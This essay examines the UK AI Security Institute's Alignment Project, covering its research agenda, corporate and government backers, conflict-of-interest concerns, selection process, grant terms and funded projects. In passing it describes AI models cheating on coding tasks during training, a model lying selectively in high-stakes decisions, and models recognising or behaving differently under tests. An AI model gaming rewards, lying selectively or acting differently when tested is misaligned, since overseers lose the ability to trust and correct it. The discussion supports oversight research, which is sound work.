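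Other questions could have answers that developers wouldn't like. When a model learns to cheat on coding tasks during training, developers usually fix the task that allowed it. On its reinforcement learning page, the institute suggests that these fixes may leave harder-to-catch forms of cheating untouched, and asks theorists to work out whether models will learn increasingly complex tricks as a result. If so, developers could be making their models harder to oversee.

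Filling gaps was probably the right default for a fund that needed both academics and companies to take part, but some of the gaps were small. Debate, for example, began with researchers at OpenAI, and Google DeepMind staff helped write the theory that the institute was asking others to extend.

### Does money move scientists to new subjects?

The agenda can create new alignment researchers only if scientists are willing to change what they work on. The economist Kyle Myers studied this in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), using data from the US National Institutes of Health. The agency funds medical research on subjects scientists choose and also sets money aside for particular topics. Myers compared those topics with scientists' earlier work and estimated how the money on offer affected whether they applied.

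He found that scientists would change the direction of their research, but that even a small change took a large amount of money. The targeted grants also tended to attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost.

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues examined millions of papers and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new papers tended to have.

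These findings support the way the institute wrote its agenda. A complexity theorist who takes up debate can apply her existing methods to it, so she has less to learn and gives up less than someone who retrains as a machine-learning engineer. Theorists also have no laboratory equipment to replace, so less money may be needed to draw them to a new topic than to draw the biomedical scientists Myers studied.

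The same design makes it easy for applicants to relabel their existing work. The institute's learning theory page lists questions about why certain standard training techniques work so well and what role random noise plays in training. Learning theorists were studying both before the Alignment Project existed. A grant for such a project could produce useful work, but it wouldn't necessarily have led anyone to change what they study.

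The institute used a conference as well as money to attract people. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) announced plans for an invitation-only conference in London in October 2025. Irving posted the announcement that August on a chat forum for users of Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Irving wrote that the conference and the fund both aimed to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification working on safety, including people new to safety.

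Some specialists have since applied their fields to alignment. The agenda recommended earlier work by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on how to design rules for people with private information. In 2026 they wrote *Mechanism design for alignment and control* with Andrew Koh. Ilan Newman and Mario Szegedy, both established complexity theorists, worked with Irving on *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

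Cryptographers have also taken up the subject. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether an AI system can convince an overseer that it is right without revealing its private evidence, and extends a proof of the limits on this to the debate setting. The Australian government, whose AI Safety Institute also backs the Alignment Project, funded *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

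This is encouraging, but AI became a much bigger subject over the same period, and many economists and theorists would have turned to it anyway. A proper test would compare the later publications of grant winners with those of applicants who narrowly missed out. If both groups moved into alignment at the same rate, the grants didn't cause the move, although the agenda still might have.

### The objection that theory arrives too late

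A developer could reasonably question the use of this work, since theorems take years to mature and companies release new models every few months. When the institute published its agenda, nobody had tested the 2025 debate rules on language models or people. Even with the older rules, researchers had struggled to show benefits from exchanges longer than two turns.

The guarantees may also be the wrong kind. Under most of them, a model will be right in all but a small share of cases. The alignment team recognised that this offers little protection if the model can choose which cases to get wrong. For example, a model that is honest 99.9% of the time could lie only in the one decision in a thousand that matters most.

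*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for using safety cases mostly to justify releasing a system that already exists. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. If this criticism is right, theorists could fix every flaw in the debate argument and still have little effect on how a company designs its models.

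The best reply is that theory needs public money for the same reasons that developers neglect it. A theorem may not be useful for years, and competitors can read it for free. Theorists don't need access to a company's secret models, so those at universities avoid one of the main disadvantages of working there. The alignment team also argued that experiments on today's models may not provide enough evidence about much more capable ones. A proof about debate will still apply to new models if its assumptions hold for them.

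Debate is also closer to current practice than it looks. Li and colleagues point out that some large-scale training for mathematical reasoning already uses something like it, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. But they don't claim that this came from the institute's work, and mathematics is an easier case than the open-ended tasks the institute wants to use debate for.

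Some of the theory could be useful even if debate fails. One reader who commented on the alignment team's post didn't expect debate to work but thought many of its subproblems would be broadly useful. Negative results can also help. Li and colleagues' proof gives other theorists a reason to stop looking for better rules that treat the judge as a black box, and to study how human judgment works instead.

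Theoretical grants should do better on the counterfactual test than on the test of use, because few companies would pay for this work themselves and few could apply it soon. The most valuable projects may therefore be the ones that connect theory to practice. The institute's agenda asked for one such project, which would run the newer debate rules with existing language models on questions that have known answers and measure whether the judge gets more of them right. A developer could repeat that experiment on its own models without reading the proof.

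## Raising money from AI companies and other governments

The institute published its research agenda before it had enough money for all the good proposals it would receive. The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. By 20 February 2026, when the institute named the first 60 projects, the total had passed £27 million. OpenAI had supplied nearly half of the increase.

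The institute started with nine partners and planned to add more. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it invited more governments, charities and companies to offer grants, computing credits or investment in start-ups. Six more partners had joined by February, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

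### Who gave what

The amounts are public for only three of the contributions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offered up to £5 million in credits. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), as it announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The Government of Canada (2025) promised 1 million Canadian dollars (roughly £550,000).

Anthropic is providing computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* and City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*, but neither article gives an amount.

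| Backer | Type of organisation | Joined | Form of support | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | July 2025 | Cash and staff time | Not public |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Canadian government and a research charity | July 2025 | Cash for Canadian projects | Up to C$1 million (about £550,000) |
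| UK Research and Innovation | British public research funder | July 2025 | Not public | Not public |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | British public funder of high-risk research | July 2025 | Not public | Not public |
| Amazon Web Services | Company | July 2025 | Cloud computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | Frontier developer | July 2025 | Computing resources | Not public |
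| Schmidt Sciences | Charity | July 2025 | Not public | Not public |
| Halcyon Futures | Charity | July 2025 | Not public | Not public |
| Safe AI Fund | Venture capital fund | July 2025 | Probably venture capital | Not public |
| OpenAI | Frontier developer | February 2026 | Cash | £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | Company | February 2026 | Funding, form unclear | Not public |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Australian government | February 2026 | Not public | Not public |
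| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Charitable fund | February 2026 | Not public | Not public |
| Sympatico Ventures | Venture capital firm | February 2026 | Probably venture capital | Not public |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Charity | February 2026 | Helps administer OpenAI's grant | Any money of its own not public |

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 21% of the £27 million total. At the average award of £450,000, it would pay for about 12 projects. The total rose by £12 million between July and February, so the other £6.4 million came from the remaining new backers or from existing ones that gave more. These figures don't show how much of that came from Microsoft.

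The British government hasn't published its own share either, so outsiders can't tell whether taxpayers or companies paid for most of the fund. The table lists the companies separately, but Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic.

A university or charity that gets a grant gives up no ownership, while a start-up may get venture capital in exchange for shares. The forum post *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals* said founders could get $100,000 to $2 million. It also named Google DeepMind as a collaborator, but the company isn't on any official list of backers. The mention may refer to an adviser who works there.

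### Do Amazon's credits count towards the total?

The public documents conflict on whether the fund's total includes the AWS credits. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025), an article for CIFAR, describes a fund of over £15 million and lists the credits as provided "in addition". The Canadian government described a £15.9 million investment from a coalition that included AWS, which suggests that the credits were part of it. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it had £15 million to distribute to projects. That sounds like cash, but a project's funding package could include credits.

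If the £27 million includes the full £5 million in credits, £22 million is left for salaries and other costs. OpenAI's share of that would be about 25%, and its money would pay for 15 average grants instead of 12.

The average funding per project is another reason to suspect that the total may include more than cash. In November 2025, Irving said the fund was £13–17 million short of what it needed to support about 100 promising applications. If that was on top of the original £15 million, funding them all would have cost £28–32 million, or about £300,000 each. The institute then raised its total to £27 million but funded only 60 projects, at an average of £450,000. The winners may have asked for more money than the others, or part of the £27 million may have been credits or venture capital, which can't pay a university researcher's salary.

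### What Canada and Australia got

Canada reserved its contribution for Canadian research. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four projects won C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. That is about £90,000 per project, a fifth of the fund's average. The first year costs C$660,000, so the promised C$1 million can extend only two of the four projects unless Canada adds more.

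This was a good deal for Canada because the British institute had already written the agenda and organised the competition, and the Canadian winners also get computing resources and expert support. One of them, Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, will estimate the risk of failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing, which was one of the agenda's questions.

Canada could have paid for the same projects without joining the fund, since CIFAR already supported 12 other AI safety projects. Three of the four project leaders, including Jiang, held research chairs under a CIFAR programme. The exception is Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto, who plans to use simulated data from particle physics to study how AI systems learn. He seems closer to the kind of newcomer the institute wanted to attract.

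Reserved money can also add less to a fund than its face value. If a Canadian proposal would have won anyway, Canada's contribution frees the same amount for someone else. But if it wouldn't have won, the money pays for it instead of a proposal from, say, Brazil that reviewers thought was stronger.

It's harder to say what Australia got, because neither its contribution nor any conditions are public. In May 2026 it signed an agreement with Britain to share expertise on testing AI systems and carry out joint research (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Memorandum of understanding on AI safety and security collaboration*, 2026). Australia was then still setting up its own institute, so help from an experienced one could have been worth more to it than a few grants. It's unclear whether its contribution to the fund helped secure the agreement. The Australian AI Safety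 Institute has its own agreements with frontier developers, so it doesn't depend on the fund for a relationship with them.

The US government isn't a backer, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are all American companies. The foreign governments that joined brought money and some prestige, but they have little more legal power over these companies than Britain does.

### OpenAI's money came after the review

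The order of events is the best evidence on whether OpenAI influenced the choice of projects:

- **30 July 2025:** The fund opened. Anthropic and AWS were already backers, but OpenAI wasn't.
- **10 September:** Applications closed, with more than 800 received.
- **15 October:** Shortlisted teams were due to submit full proposals.
- **27 November:** Irving (2025) posted on social media that his team had reviewed the applications and was looking for £13–17 million more.
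- **10 February 2026:** The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, announced that it had won a two-year grant to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them.
- **20 February:** The government announced the 60 winners, along with the money from OpenAI and Microsoft.

OpenAI said that its grant did not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", and that it would let the fund support more projects that experts had already vetted. The institute had a list of good proposals and not enough money to fund them all, so OpenAI's contribution should mainly have let it go further down the list. The dates fit this account, since at least one winner knew about its grant before OpenAI's contribution became public, though OpenAI and the institute may have agreed terms earlier.

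However, the fund's rules left room for influence. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria" at the final stage. OpenAI could therefore have applied its own criteria without changing the process. Suppose a company picked its favourite 12 of 40 vetted proposals. It could skip one designed to show that the company's monitoring doesn't work, and still truthfully say that experts had approved everything it paid for.

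There's no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the natural reading of its statement is that it stayed out of the selection. The institute could remove the doubt by publishing which backer paid for which project. Anthropic's position is less clear, because it was a backer throughout the competition and apparently hasn't made a similar statement.

### The agenda, the advisers and the next round

A company that takes no part in selecting grants may still influence which questions the fund covers. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* named Anthropic and AWS as backers when the institute published its agenda. OpenAI had not yet joined, so its contribution couldn't have influenced the agenda. Anthropic could have commented on a draft, though there is no public sign that it did. The institute may also have avoided some subjects without being asked, hoping for contributions from more companies, but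 it kept the awkward question about cheating during training.

The fund also has seven expert advisers, who the UK AI Security Institute says "will guide the direction and research focus". Two have ties to frontier developers. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, is on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine is a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind. Kolter was an adviser from the launch, nearly seven months before the government announced OpenAI's contribution. The others are Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser, Andrea Lincoln, Marcelo Mattar and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research.

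It would be hard to assemble a good board without such ties, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. The institute hasn't published what the advisers recommended or whether they commented on individual proposals. This matters for Bengio too, because LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, won one of the 60 grants. The institute had told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but it didn't explain in its announcement how it had handled Bengio's possible conflict.

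Another tie to an AI company emerged in 2026, when Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, one of the fund's public backers, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his position at the agency. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She was writing about ARIA's spending in general, not the Alignment Project, whose first grants had gone out months earlier. But anyone planning another round with the same backers would have to consider her concern.

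A second round would also remove the best argument that the selection is independent of OpenAI. UK ministers said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the round would open in summer 2026, but the institute later said that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. If it does run one with the same backers, OpenAI and Microsoft will already be involved while the institute is revising the agenda and deciding how to score proposals.

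### What research on industry funding suggests

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It argued that technology companies, including OpenAI, could get the same four benefits that tobacco companies got from academic research: a more responsible public image, influence over universities, influence over scientists' research questions, and contact with academics who might be useful to them.

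The Abdallas argued that industry money distorts research whatever the donor's motives. They noted that Google had used this reasoning itself when it dismissed criticism from a campaign group because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group. The Abdallas didn't claim to know what the companies intended. Lawsuits had exposed the tobacco industry's internal documents, but nobody had comparable evidence about technology companies.

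The tobacco industry's research council shows how a fund can look independent while steering research. It had distinguished scientific advisers and gave hundreds of millions of dollars to university researchers, some of whom did good work. But most of the money went to projects unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually made the decisions, and they refused to fund proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. In a 1990 court case, jurors received a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

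The Alignment Project differs from tobacco-funded research in two important ways. Government staff and outside experts reviewed the proposals, and the programme starts from the premise that advanced AI could be dangerous. A tobacco company wouldn't have paid for a fund whose stated purpose was to prevent deaths from smoking. The publicity benefit is similar, though, because a developer can cite its contribution when asked whether it takes safety seriously.

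Companies can also shape a field without persuading any scientist to change a conclusion. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this process industrial selection. For example, five of ten researchers might think that better training will make AI safe, while the other five think that companies should stop building larger models. If a company funds only the first five, they can hire more students and publish more papers, and they will later sit on the committees that choose whom to hire and fund. The field then leans towards the company's preferred view, even though all ten researchers have been honest.

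Experts had assessed the proposals before OpenAI's contribution became public, which offers some protection against this. But the fund still selects by subject. It pays for research on how to align and control AI systems, which developers can support without accepting that they should build those systems more slowly. The institute did accept non-technical proposals that matched its priorities, but an economist studying whether competition leads companies to release models too early would have found it harder to fit the agenda.

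Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe how companies fund research that draws attention away from their products. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for studies of the link between obesity and lack of exercise. Social media companies supported work on nudging users to share less misinformation, rather than on the design of their platforms. Alignment research doesn't fit this pattern well because researchers look for faults in the product itself.

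Company money may also affect who reads the research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers with such funding were cited more, but were also more insular and relied more on recent work. This doesn't prove that the money caused the difference, because companies may choose researchers who are already successful. A close connection to industry could even help a fund that wants developers to use its results, though insularity would be a bigger problem for one that wants newcomers from other fields.

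### An earlier partnership with Amazon

The US government tried a similar arrangement in 2019, when the National Science Foundation and Amazon agreed to fund research on fairness in AI. Researchers objected almost immediately. According to VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research*, they pointed out that Amazon would pay only part of the cost and could review a project's budget and negotiate terms before signing an agreement. Amazon's staff could also advise the projects.

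AIwire (2019) reported that the programme's safeguards had done little to reassure the critics. One of them, the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, accepted that companies should contribute to debates about AI but argued that organisations working to make it fair and beneficial "must be publicly funded" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, 2019). He also wanted governments to make companies share enough data for others to hold them accountable.

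The timing of OpenAI's contribution looks better than that of Amazon's, since Amazon was involved before researchers applied. But the Alignment Project would still fail Benkler's test, and passing it would have left the fund with fewer resources. Without OpenAI's money, the fund would have had £21.4 million, enough for about 48 average grants. Turning down Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS as well would have meant even fewer projects, or less computing power for the remaining ones.

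### A hold on the companies or cheap credit?

Co-funding arguably gives the government some leverage over developers. OpenAI is paying for research that it doesn't direct, and some of it could show that the company's methods don't work. OpenAI would look bad if it then ignored findings from a programme it had publicly praised. OpenAI also said in its announcement that companies have no special advantage in many kinds of useful research, and the institute can quote this if OpenAI later dismisses a result because it came from outsiders.

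But a company that has already paid has no obligation to do anything else. The institute could threaten to reject its next contribution, but that would hurt the institute more than the company. The Abdallas give a discouraging example, the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies founded in 2016 to develop good practices with charities and academics. The human rights group Access Now later left because it had seen no sign that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes. Those companies had joined an organisation created to discuss their conduct, whereas OpenAI has only given money to a research fund.

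The less flattering view is that the companies bought a good reputation for little money. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, questioned how seriously the companies and the British government were taking the fund when it was so small compared with spending on AI development. In return for their contributions, the companies appeared in government press releases next to respected scientists, and the deputy prime minister called OpenAI and Microsoft's support "invaluable". Amazon's credits probably cost it less than their face value, and they introduce researchers to a service that they may later pay for.

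Other critics of the fund have been less specific. City AM wrote that the fund's heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about independence, but didn't name anyone making that argument. Mark Boost, who runs Civo, a British cloud company that competes with Amazon and Microsoft, welcomed the investment but warned in Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) against depending too much on foreign technology companies. His main concern was control over data and infrastructure.

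Both views could be right, since a company can improve its image by paying for research that wouldn't otherwise happen. Because so many good proposals went unfunded, OpenAI's money very likely paid for some that would have been rejected without it. That is a benefit, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI trains or releases its models any differently.

To gain more influence over developers, the institute would have needed to attach conditions to their contributions. It could have asked each developer to give grantees access to unreleased models, assign an engineer to every relevant project, and reply publicly within 90 days to any finding about its systems. Neither the institute nor OpenAI mentioned any such conditions when they announced the contribution. The best time to negotiate them was before the institute accepted the money, but it was then publicly seeking at least £13 million and was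 in a poor position to bargain.

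## Selecting projects and setting the grant terms

Researchers who applied to the Alignment Project for money faced far more publicly known conditions than the companies that paid into it. They went through two rounds of assessment, and successful applicants signed contracts covering their work, reporting requirements and payment schedule.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants began with an expression of interest, which allowed 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for outputs and timing, and 200 for the budget. They also listed their five most relevant earlier works. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation covering the whole grant period, which ruled out most PhD students. The UK AI Security Institute offered to pair independent researchers with an organisation that could manage the money.

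Staff then checked that each organisation was legally registered, financially sound and unlikely to commit fraud, partly with Spotlight, a government tool for vetting grant applicants. Researchers could be in any country, subject to money-laundering checks. The institute reserved the right to make further checks, but it didn't list a national security test.

Eligible applications went to the research sponsors, the institute's own researchers, who judged them on five questions:

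1. Does the project fit the fund's aims, and preferably its research agenda?
2. Can the team do the work with the time and money it wants?
3. Is the idea more than a small improvement on existing research?
4. Will the project produce clear outputs, with a plan for getting them to people who could use them?
5. Does the team have the skills and track record to deliver?

A proposal had to pass all five tests, so strength in one area couldn't make up for weakness in another. If a typical proposal had an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, about 33% of proposals would pass them all. This rule favors solid proposals over brilliant but uneven ones. For example, a mathematician who had an original idea but didn't know who might use it should, in theory, fail the fourth test.

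The shortlisted teams spent about four weeks writing full proposals with a sponsor's help. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals independently of the sponsors. The figures below come from the UK AI Security Institute.

| Stage | Who judged | Proposals | Successful | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expression of interest | Research sponsors | Over 800 | 101 | Up to 13% |
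| Full proposal | Expert reviewers and moderation board | 101 | 60 | 59% |
| Whole process | | Over 800 | 60 | Up to 7.5% |

About 94% of the rejections came at the first stage, when the institute's own researchers judged each proposal on roughly 1,200 words. In the systemic safety programme, outside reviewers had handled the first stage and let through about a quarter of the applications.

The institute also planned to make this first cut within a week of the deadline. Eight hundred forms at full length would total 960,000 words, about the length of ten novels. Sponsors could have read the early applications in August, but researchers tend to apply at the last minute.

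The 60 winners received about £450,000 each on average, though individual grants could be far smaller or larger.

### Thirteen weeks late

The UK AI Security Institute told applicants to expect decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025, three to five weeks after they submitted full proposals. It announced the winners on 20 February 2026, 13 weeks after the later date. The process took 29 weeks from launch to announcement instead of 16. Some teams, including the one at the ELLIS Institute, learned the decision before the announcement.

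The search for more money probably explains part of the delay, because the institute had finished reviewing by late November and was still short of funds. The delay helped teams that would otherwise have missed out, but it made hiring harder. A university can't safely offer a researcher a job until it knows it has the grant, and a good candidate may not wait three months.

Applicants had already worried about hiring under the original timetable, under which projects would start about two weeks after both sides signed the contract. The institute replied that applicants could build recruitment time into their plans.

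### The research sponsor

A sponsor advised each shortlisted team on its scope, methods, risks and budget, and checked the full proposal before the team submitted it. The institute later described this as helping teams sharpen their "theory of change", meaning their account of how the research would affect the world. After the award, grantees typically have a monthly call with their sponsor.

The institute probably has more influence over a project during those four weeks than at any other time. Neither side has signed an agreement, so the plan is easy to change, and the applicant has a strong reason to listen to someone who knows what the institute wants. This could be the most valuable part of the programme for a newcomer. An economist, for example, might learn that her model assumes something untrue of language models before she spends two years on it.

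The same advice could also steer newcomers towards questions the institute already understands, such as debate, when the fund was meant to bring in different ideas. The institute kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", so that they couldn't argue for projects they had helped to design. That protects the final decision, but sponsors had already chosen the shortlist and shaped every project on it.

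Sponsors could have used these weeks to connect projects with developers, for example by asking each team to find a company engineer who would test its results. The selection criteria didn't require anything so specific. Applicants were asked to consider how their research fitted "industry or regulatory needs", and a plan to publish a paper and brief some officials might have been enough.

### Who owns the results and who can publish them

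Grantees own what they produce but give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use the work and to let others use it. If a university team builds a tool for monitoring AI agents, the institute could apparently pass it to OpenAI or Anthropic at no charge, even if the university would rather sell it. This removes one obstacle to developers using the work, though it could put off a start-up that hopes to sell exclusive rights.

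The institute didn't repeat the systemic programme's open-source rule in its guidance to applicants, but some grantees intend to release their work anyway. The ELLIS Institute has promised open-source tests, training recipes and code from its project.

The rules on publication are less clear. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the funder and the type of project, and that they should agree these with the funder before releasing results. There are good reasons to hold back some alignment research, since a method for training a model to behave well only during tests could help someone build such a model. But academics need publications to get jobs, and a researcher who isn't sure she can publish may pick a less sensitive question.

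The freedom to publish looks fairly safe on government-funded projects. DSIT, the department that housed the institute at the time, published an example of its contract, under which publishing and publicising results is a proper use of a research grant. The contract defines confidential information broadly enough to include anything the two sides develop during the project, but grantees only have to keep secret what belongs to the department. Since they own their results, they should normally be free to publish them. Work done jointly with a sponsor could be harder to classify.

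Other funders can set different terms in their own contracts. OpenAI promised not to influence the selection of projects, but its announcement doesn't cover publication. A team that uses OpenAI's money to look for flaws in OpenAI's monitoring would want to know whether the company could delay the paper. There is no sign that it can, and the institute could clarify this by publishing the terms.

### Six months or two years?

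The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, compared with six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. It said this was not a strict limit, but much of its paperwork is written for projects of that length. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes long-term equipment because projects "are expected to be for 4 to 6 months only", and the example contract has six monthly payments.

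Six months is enough for an existing team to run a well-defined experiment, such as trying the newer debate rules on current models. It is a poor fit for a difficult proof, or for anyone who has to recruit first. The grants are also large for such a short period. Spending £450,000 in six months would pay for nine researchers at £100,000 a year each, including overheads, which is more people than most theory groups could take on at once.

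In practice, the AI Security Institute was flexible in at least one case. The ELLIS Institute has a two-year government grant that pays for five full-time researchers.

### Monthly reports and late payment

Each month under the example contract, grantees report on the project and the department reviews it. Frequent contact helps the institute notice a project in trouble, and newcomers get regular advice. It suits theoretical work less well, because a mathematician can spend four months on a proof that fails and find the right one in the fifth. Since her payments depend on milestones, she has a reason to promise small steps she knows she can complete.

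The contract also gives the department much more freedom than the grantee. After a review, DSIT can raise or cut the grant, rewrite the performance measures or end the agreement. It can change the scope of the work with reasonable written notice, while the grantee can't change the work at all. Ending a grant without fault requires 30 working days' notice, down from three months in the department's standard terms.

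Research often needs to change direction. The theorists who found an error in the 2025 debate paper had to repair the theorem before they could improve on it. If this contract had paid them to extend the original theorem, they would have needed the department's agreement to repair it instead. A sensible sponsor would have supported the change, but the government would have made the final decision.

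Grantees get their money monthly in arrears, as under the Challenge Fund's revised terms. A team claims January's costs by about the middle of February, and the department pays within 30 days of approving the claim, so the money might arrive in mid-March. By then, a team spending an average grant evenly over two years would have spent about £47,000 of its own money. The institute offered to consider one advance payment in exceptional cases, which could help a small charity.

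The fund is more generous about what it covers. It pays all of a project's eligible costs, and grantees can add 20% of their salary bill for overheads without having to justify the figure. But it won't pay for:

- training, because the institute expects teams to have the skills already
- a full four-year PhD, although it will support a student's work during the project
- the cost of setting up a new organisation
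- a reserve for unexpected costs

The training rule is odd for a fund that wants people from other fields, though these researchers can get free advice from their sponsor. Ending a grant agreement when the lead researcher moves to another university could also hurt younger researchers, who tend to be on short contracts and move more often.

Companies face further limits because British subsidy law restricts how much a government can give a business. A company that had received more than £315,000 in small subsidies over three years could be ineligible. Government-funded grantees also can't use the money for commercial activity. A company could take venture capital instead, though this might come with tighter limits on publication. These rules stop taxpayers from subsidising one business against its competitors, but they also disadvantage start-ups that sell safety tools to AI companies. Such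 start-ups may be better placed than a university to get a developer to use their work.

### Where the institute's control ends

The institute's control weakens as a project goes on. Before work begins, it writes the questions, chooses the shortlist and helps to write the proposals. It can still redirect or stop a government-funded project later, but doing so wastes some of the money already spent. When the final report arrives, there is almost nothing left to change, and the institute uses it to check whether the grantee delivered what it had promised.

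The funder's control doesn't extend to frontier developers, because its contract is with the grantee's host organisation. The published terms place no duties on developers, though a developer could place duties on the grantee through its own funding agreement.

DSIT's grant terms let grantees use the money to give evidence to parliamentary committees and to advise the government, but not to lobby for a change in the law. If a developer ignored evidence that its safeguards didn't work, a grantee could therefore use grant money to explain the problem to MPs.

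### Signs of poor selection

Funders often favour people who are already successful, and some of the fund's rules did too. The institute asked for a track record and warned career changers that approval was less likely without one. The three projects it highlighted when it announced the winners came from Bengio's LawZero, a team led by professors at Yale and MIT, and two researchers at Stanford. But institutions pick famous names for publicity, so these three may not be typical. The fund was also looking for people well known in other fields, such as economics, who were new to alignment. The ELLIS grant shows that a long-established research group wasn't essential, since two of the grant's three leaders joined the ELLIS institute in September and October 2025, around the time of the competition.

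According to the UK government, 466 institutions in 42 countries applied, but the winning projects are in only eight. This could reflect a bias towards rich countries with famous universities, though a low success rate could also produce much of the same pattern. If every proposal had a 7.5% chance of winning, a country with five applications would have a 68% chance of winning nothing. Knowing how many applications came from each country would help to show which explanation is right.

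The first stage may also have rejected good ideas, because the sponsors had little material to judge and planned to read it quickly. They turned down about 700 proposals at this stage without giving individual feedback. The institute invited these applicants to revise their proposals for a later round, which has not yet opened. This was a discouraging introduction to alignment for theorists considering the subject for the first time.

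A funder can also waste money by paying for work that would have happened anyway. The AI Security Institute had guarded against this in the Challenge Fund's rules, but none of the Alignment Project's five criteria covers it. The contract bans grantees from secretly taking money from two funders for the same work, but a university could still use the grant for a project it had intended to fund itself and spend its own money on something else.

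The highlighted projects differ in how much they depended on the institute's funding. LawZero's grant supports Scientist AI, a system central to the nonprofit's plans, so some of that work would probably have gone ahead without the institute. One of the Stanford researchers had already helped develop the training method used in their project, but the grant pays for testing it at a larger scale, which the researchers might not have been able to afford otherwise.

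The 41 teams that lost in the final stage could provide better evidence of whether the winners needed the grants. Reviewers had taken the losing teams' proposals seriously, and sponsors had helped improve them. If most of these teams did the same research with other money, many of the 60 winners could probably have done so too.

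## What the funded alignment projects study and have produced

The institute publishes a full list of the Alignment Project's winners. The table below covers 11 projects that the institute, the researchers' employers or the researchers' papers describe in some detail. Most of the information comes from the UK AI Security Institute, Brooks, the ELLIS Institute and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The last column is a judgement based on each team's field and earlier work.

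| Team | Based at | Main field | Subject | New to alignment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Yale and MIT, US | Economics | Incentives and memory in AI agents | Yes |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Stanford, US | Physics | A more predictable training method | Yes |
| John Duchi, Benjamin Van Roy, Ramesh Johari | Stanford, US | Statistics | Data on human preferences | Mostly |
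| Benjamin Van Roy | Stanford, US | Reinforcement learning | How training can produce a dangerous AI system | Partly |
| Linglong Kong | University of Alberta, Canada | Statistics | Correcting models that are already in use | Yes |
| Bei Jiang | University of Alberta, Canada | Statistics | Estimating the risk of rare failures | Yes |
| Yonatan Kahn | University of Toronto, Canada | Physics | How models learn from data | Yes |
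| Zhijing Jin | University of Toronto, Canada | Computer science | Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | No |
| LawZero | Nonprofit, Canada | Computer science | An AI system without goals of its own | No |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute, Germany | Computer science | Models that recognise tests | No |
| Arcadia Impact | Nonprofit, UK | Computer science | Whether a popular training technique works | No |

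Universities host eight of the 11 projects, nonprofits run two and a research institute runs one, so none is at a company. These shares may not hold for all 60 winners. Canada has five of the 11, partly because CIFAR announced every project that Canada paid for. The table also covers only four of the eight countries that GovConExec reported for the whole group.

Six of the teams appear to be new to alignment, counting Duchi's, and four were already working on AI safety. Van Roy is in between, since he had studied how models learn from human feedback before he won the grant. Only the newcomers can be evidence of field-building, and that evidence will be better once the grants end and they either stay with alignment or return to their old subjects.

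### What the projects are trying to do

LawZero wants to change what a model learns from text. Companies first train language models to predict what people write, including things that aren't true. If thousands of web pages recommend a diet as a cure for cancer, a model may learn to recommend it too. LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to keep track of where each claim came from and how far to trust the source. The model would then learn that certain websites recommend the diet, without learning to treat the diet as a cure.

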